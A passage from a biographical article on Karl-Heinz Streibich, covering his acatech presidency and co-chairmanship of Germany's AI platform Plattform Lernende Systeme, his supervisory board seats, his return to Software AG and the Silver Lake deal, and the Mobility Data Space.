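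Part of his remedy was a more uniform European market. Software AG had used 24 different payroll systems in 26 European countries, he said, and companies could not grow as large as Google under such conditions. He would have accepted Germany paying another €100 billion a year to the EU if necessary.

Willi Rugen, the bdvb president, agreed about the market but questioned Streibich's prediction that the United States would lose its technological lead to China. He pointed out that the American government was preventing ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, from delivering its equipment to Chinese customers, so gaps in technology clearly still existed. Streibich replied that this was why Europe had to become independent. This is a fair answer about Europe's dependence, since European customers could face the same pressure, but it does not resolve Rugen's doubt about China.

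### Risks from advanced AI

Streibich did not mention catastrophic harm from AI or people losing control of it in any of these statements. He came closest in *bdvb aktuell*, where he said that people risk degenerating as technology relieves them of more and more work, and that technology would soon understand and decide "considerably more" than human beings. He said this made the ethical debate about AI important, and he doubted that humanity had ever been at a more exciting turning point.

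Streibich expected profound change soon. He did not say what might go wrong if machines made most of the decisions, or what limits he would set. He then warned that Europeans must not merely talk about the technology while others developed it. In a handful of press quotations and one interview, the risk he raised most directly was that Europe would fall behind, but these sources can't establish everything he thought about the subject in nearly four years as co-chair.

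### How independent, and how effective?

The platform's structure gives reason to doubt its claim to be an independent broker. The research ministry founded it, appoints its steering committee and provides one of the two chairs, and the committee advises the government on AI policy. Seven of the committee's ten ordinary members on acatech's list work for companies, and none represents a trade union or a consumer group.

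By the platform's own account, the ministry chose the committee to represent different disciplines, industries and company sizes, and it does include small software firms as well as Bosch and Continental. People from civil society sit in the working groups, which write most of the papers, so they can influence what the platform recommends but have less say in which subjects it takes up.

It is also difficult to tell how much the platform achieved. Outside experts reviewed acatech in 2016, before the platform existed and before Streibich became president. They rated the quality of its work as very high and the demand for it as very good, though demand for advice does not show that the advice influenced policy. They also thought its basic funding inadequate and recommended a substantial increase, according to acatech (2018).

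Streibich told *bdvb aktuell* that performance measures too often record what an organisation has done or paid for, when its effect is what counts. By that stricter standard, the map, the scenarios and the progress report are only evidence of activity. To show an effect, the platform would need to identify research that reached the market, or a policy that changed, because of its work.

### His successors

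Spath left the presidency in March 2021, and Streibich served his last year alongside Jan Wörner. On 25 March 2022 acatech announced that the Executive Board had elected Reinhard Ploss, the departing chief executive of the chipmaker Infineon, to succeed Streibich. Wörner said Streibich left "a lasting legacy". The academy credited Streibich with putting innovation and technological sovereignty at the centre of the policy agenda, though the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had also done a great deal to put them there. Streibich stayed on as a permanent guest of the board to work on data spaces. He already chaired the supervisory board of the Mobility Data Space.

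Ploss also succeeded Streibich as co-chair of the platform, alongside the new research minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger. The fortiss notice naming them probably dates from around September 2022, when *Platform Lernende Systeme* (2022), from the Munich machine learning centre MCML, reported new heads for the working groups. Wörner later took over the seat, though the date is unclear, and Claudia Eckert, a professor of IT security, followed on 1 July 2025. She was still chairing the steering committee in June 2026, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme (2026). Streibich and Ploss came from industry, but Spath, Wörner and Eckert were presidents for science, so the seat has never been reserved for a business leader.

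## Supervisory board and advisory posts, 2011 to 2026

Streibich joined the supervisory board of the machinery maker Dürr in 2011 and has sat on at least one supervisory board ever since. The work is part-time, so he could hold several seats while running Software AG and keep them when he moved to acatech. In 2025, for example, he attended all 13 meetings of Deutsche Telekom's supervisory board and his committee combined, according to the company's *To our shareholders*.

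| Company | Dates | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dürr (machinery) | 2011 to May 2020 | Member, chair from 2018 |
| Deutsche Telekom | October 2013 to April 2026 | Member |
| Deutsche Messe (trade fairs) | 2013 to 2017 | Member |
| Wittenstein (drive systems) | 2017 to 2019 | Member |
| Siemens Healthineers | Since March 2018 | Member, deputy chair from 2023 |
| Munich Re (reinsurance) | April 2019 to 2024 | Member |
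| Software AG | 2020 to January 2022 | Chair |

The dates for Deutsche Messe and Wittenstein are less certain than the others because his CVs from Siemens Healthineers omit both companies. The CVs also omit Dürr and his return to Software AG, but company announcements confirm both.

### The limit of five seats

Streibich stepped down as chair of Dürr's supervisory board on 28 May 2020 to chair Software AG's. The German Corporate Governance Code, a set of recommendations for listed companies, advises people without an executive post to hold no more than five supervisory board seats, and it counts a chair as two. In early 2020 he was at the limit, with the Dürr chair and one seat each at Telekom, Siemens Healthineers and Munich Re. Chairing Software AG as well would have brought him to seven. Dürr's *Gerhard Federer succeeds Karl-Heinz Streibich* (2020) gives this as his reason for leaving.

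His workload had been heavier two years earlier. From March to July 2018, he ran Software AG, chaired Dürr's supervisory board and sat on three others. The code now recommends no more than two outside seats for a serving executive, but it wouldn't be fair to judge his 2018 posts by that limit because it was introduced later.

Dürr and Software AG, already partners in the ADAMOS venture, were also linked through their supervisory boards. On the day Streibich left, Dürr's shareholders elected Arnd Zinnhardt, who had been finance chief throughout Streibich's time at Software AG, to the supervisory board. Ralf Dieter, Dürr's chief executive, joined Software AG's supervisory board and chaired its audit committee. Dürr's announcement quoted Dieter thanking Streibich for "invaluable impetus for our digital transformation" but did not describe any particular project.

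### What he did on the boards

The companies mostly wanted Streibich for his knowledge of IT. Munich Re's *Nikolaus von Bomhard recommended as Chairman of the Supervisory Board* (2018) described him as "a renowned expert on digitalisation". He joined Munich Re's supervisory board in April 2019, when Henning Kagermann left it, less than a year after succeeding Kagermann at acatech. The company may well have wanted one former software executive to replace another, though it did not say so in the announcement.

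His clearest technology role was at Telekom, which owns T-Systems, a company he had helped to build. He sat on Telekom's Technology and Innovation Committee from 2019 to 2023. By 2025 he was on its Audit and Finance Committee, which covers accounting, risk, cybersecurity and data protection. That year, the committee also followed Telekom's progress in introducing AI into its systems, as one of many items on its agenda. Its job was to oversee the executives' work rather than to choose the technology.

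His Telekom term expired at the end of the shareholders' meeting on 1 April 2026, as did those of three other members. In Deutsche Telekom's *Invitation to the Shareholders' Meeting*, the supervisory board proposed re-electing two of the four. It nominated Philipp Herzig, chief technology officer of SAP, and Thomas Dohmke, chief executive of the American company Entire, for the other two seats, including Streibich's. Telekom evidently still wanted technology experience on the board, this time from people working in the industry.

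At Siemens Healthineers, he began on the Innovation and Finance Committee and became deputy chair in 2023. His title changed to "further deputy chair" a year later because German co-determination law had begun to apply to the company. Employee representatives took half the seats, and one of them became deputy chair.

Siemens Healthineers' supervisory board nominated Streibich in 2024 even though he was already 71, the age at which the company normally stops nominating people. According to the company's *Corporate Governance Statement* (2025), the board considered him essential because of his experience in information technology, digitalisation and cybersecurity. His committee work there has since had little to do with these fields. He sits on the Chairperson's Committee, which proposes executives and handles their contracts, and on the Related-Party Transactions Committee, which approves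 deals between the company and parties close to it, such as its controlling shareholder, Siemens. He is not on the innovation committee, which is now a separate body.

That second committee needs members without ties to the other party in a deal. The shareholder representatives at Siemens Healthineers considered six of their ten members, including Streibich, independent of both the company and Siemens.

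He left Munich Re in 2024, probably at the shareholders' meeting on 25 April, when all ten shareholder seats were up for election. Munich Re's *Annual General Meeting approves increased dividend of €15 per share* (2024) lists four new members, including Siemens chief executive Roland Busch, who already served with Streibich on the supervisory board of Siemens Healthineers.

### Back at Software AG

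Streibich returned to Software AG in 2020 as chair of the supervisory board, which oversaw Sanjay Brahmawar, his successor as chief executive. Under a plan named Helix, Brahmawar was moving the company from selling licences to subscriptions and cloud services, changing a business that Streibich had spent 15 years building. Streibich seems to have backed the plan. Brahmawar later called him "a strong supporter of our Helix strategy", and although this was a farewell compliment in a press release, Streibich praised the strategy in the same release.

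Annual revenue was a little over €800 million by late 2021, below the €879 million of Streibich's last full year as chief executive. A company that switches to subscriptions often reports lower revenue at first, because customers spread over several years the payments they used to make upfront, so the drop does not show that Helix was failing.

In December 2021 Software AG announced that Silver Lake, an American technology investor, would invest €344 million through convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. The notes paid 2 percent interest and ran until early 2027. Their conversion price was €46.54 a share, 20 percent above the market price. Software AG planned to spend the money on growth and acquisitions.

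On the day of the announcement, Streibich and Dieter decided to resign with effect from 31 January 2022. The company gave no reason, but their departure made room for two people from Silver Lake's side. Christian Lucas co-headed Silver Lake's European business, and the company expected him to become chair. Jim Whitehurst, a former chief executive of the software company Red Hat, was an adviser to Silver Lake. This gave Silver Lake a good deal of influence, considering that its notes would convert into only about 9 percent of the shares.

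In April 2023, Silver Lake offered €30 a share for all of Software AG. That was 23 percent below the December 2021 share price. Clifford Chance (2023), the law firm that advised Software AG, valued the deal at around €2.2 billion. The Software AG foundation, the largest shareholder, had already agreed to sell Silver Lake a 25.1 percent stake, and Silver Lake took control later that year. Streibich had left the board 15 months before the offer, so he had no vote on it.

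### Company seats and public office

Streibich's return to Software AG matters for his work on AI policy because the company had an interest in how Germany would treat AI and data. As chief executive, he had overlapped with the platform for only a few weeks in 2018. But from 2020 until January 2022, he chaired the company's supervisory board while serving as co-president of acatech and co-chair of the platform. He also sat on the boards of Telekom, Siemens Healthineers and Munich Re, which had an interest in AI and data policy too.

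The seats were also paid, unlike the acatech presidency. Telekom proposed raising its fees for 2026 to €115,000 a year for an ordinary member, with another €60,000 for sitting on the Audit and Finance Committee.

None of this shows that he favoured a company, and the companies had rules for conflicts of interest. Munich Re's supervisory board members must disclose any conflict promptly, according to its *Annual Report 2023*, and Telekom's members discuss with the chair how to proceed. Telekom reported no conflicts on its supervisory board in 2025, and all ten shareholder representatives at Munich Re considered themselves independent in 2023, but both statements date from after he had left the platform. The rules are also meant to keep board members' other interests from affecting company decisions, not to protect the advice that acatech or the platform gave the government.

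acatech, for its part, seems to regard company seats as normal for an industry president. Reinhard Ploss, who followed Streibich, joined Telekom's supervisory board in April 2023 while he was president. The overlap extended beyond the presidents too. Ann-Kristin Achleitner and Ursula Gather, who were on the Munich Re board that Streibich joined in 2019, both belonged to acatech's Executive Board by March 2022. Germany's large companies and its technology academy drew on the same fairly small group of people.

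### The Mobility Data Space

The Mobility Data Space came directly out of Streibich's work at acatech. It is a marketplace for traffic and transport data, run by a non-profit company, Datenraum Mobilität GmbH. In such data spaces, data usually passes directly from the provider to the recipient, with no central database. The provider publishes a description of its data and the terms of use, which the recipient accepts before the transfer. A car maker could, for instance, offer its vehicles' readings of icy roads to a city without giving up control of the rest of its data.

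The software is difficult to build, and a data space is also of little use until enough car makers, transport operators and public authorities take part. These organisations often compete or distrust one another. In March 2022 acatech's managing director, Manfred Rauhmeier, credited Streibich with bringing together the public and private partners who founded the venture and getting them to work together in a "pre-competitive environment". This meant that they would build the shared system jointly and compete later with the services that used it.

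Rauhmeier's account is generous because he was paying tribute to a departing president. It is still plausible, since Streibich had done something similar with ADAMOS, although his own company expected to profit from that. Rauhmeier said that the Mobility Data Space had made Streibich chair of its supervisory board partly for his "track record of neutrality and independence".

The deputy chair of the data space's supervisory board was Frank Riemensperger, a former head of the consulting firm Accenture in Germany. He and the chair were both among the leaders of Plattform Lernende Systeme, the government's AI network, where Riemensperger sat on the steering committee.

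Streibich called the Mobility Data Space "a blueprint for creating other data spaces", but added that each new one would need its own coalition of partners. Others can copy the rules and the software, but someone has to persuade a new set of competitors to join each time. Streibich also said that data spaces could give Germany and Europe digital sovereignty only if they were interoperable, meaning that their members could exchange data across them.

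### Advisory posts

Streibich has chaired the digitalisation advisory board of DAK-Gesundheit, a large public health insurer, since 2017. He began this work in digital health while still running Software AG, before he joined acatech's leadership or the board of Siemens Healthineers.

He was also on the advisory board of the Cyber Agency, a federally owned company that commissions cybersecurity research. His latest CV gives the dates as 2018 to 2023. The Org, an online directory of company staff, lists him as a member of the digital ethics council of the state government of Hesse, where Software AG has its headquarters. It gives no dates, and his CVs don't mention the seat.

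Streibich chaired acatech's Senate while he was the academy's president, according to his biography from Siemens Healthineers. He has been the Senate's honorary chair since 2022.

### AI in his 2026 CV

Siemens Healthineers published CVs of Streibich in February 2023 and April 2026. The first describes him as a "Supervisory Board Member of various companies" and lists seats at three listed companies. By April 2026, only the seat at Siemens Healthineers remained, and his term there runs until the 2027 shareholders' meeting. He still chaired DAK's digitalisation board and was honorary chair of the acatech Senate. The 2026 CV does not mention the Mobility Data Space, but it leaves out so much else that this doesn't show he had stepped down.

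In 2023 Siemens Healthineers listed his expertise under medical and healthcare technology, "incl. information technology and digitalization". The 2026 version adds artificial intelligence to that heading and cites his years as co-chair of Plattform Lernende Systeme as evidence.

He had left the platform by 2022, so the earlier CV could have listed it. The company's needs had changed more than his experience. The 2026 CV takes its categories from the company's list of board skills, and the company's governance statement for 2025 uses the same heading, including AI, for the whole supervisory board. A member counts as competent in a category if the board itself judges that they have at least "good knowledge" of it, which they can acquire through board work or regular training. The new heading is therefore weak evidence of how much Streibich knows about AI, but it shows that a co-chairmanship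 he received for his business experience now counts as a qualification in the technology.
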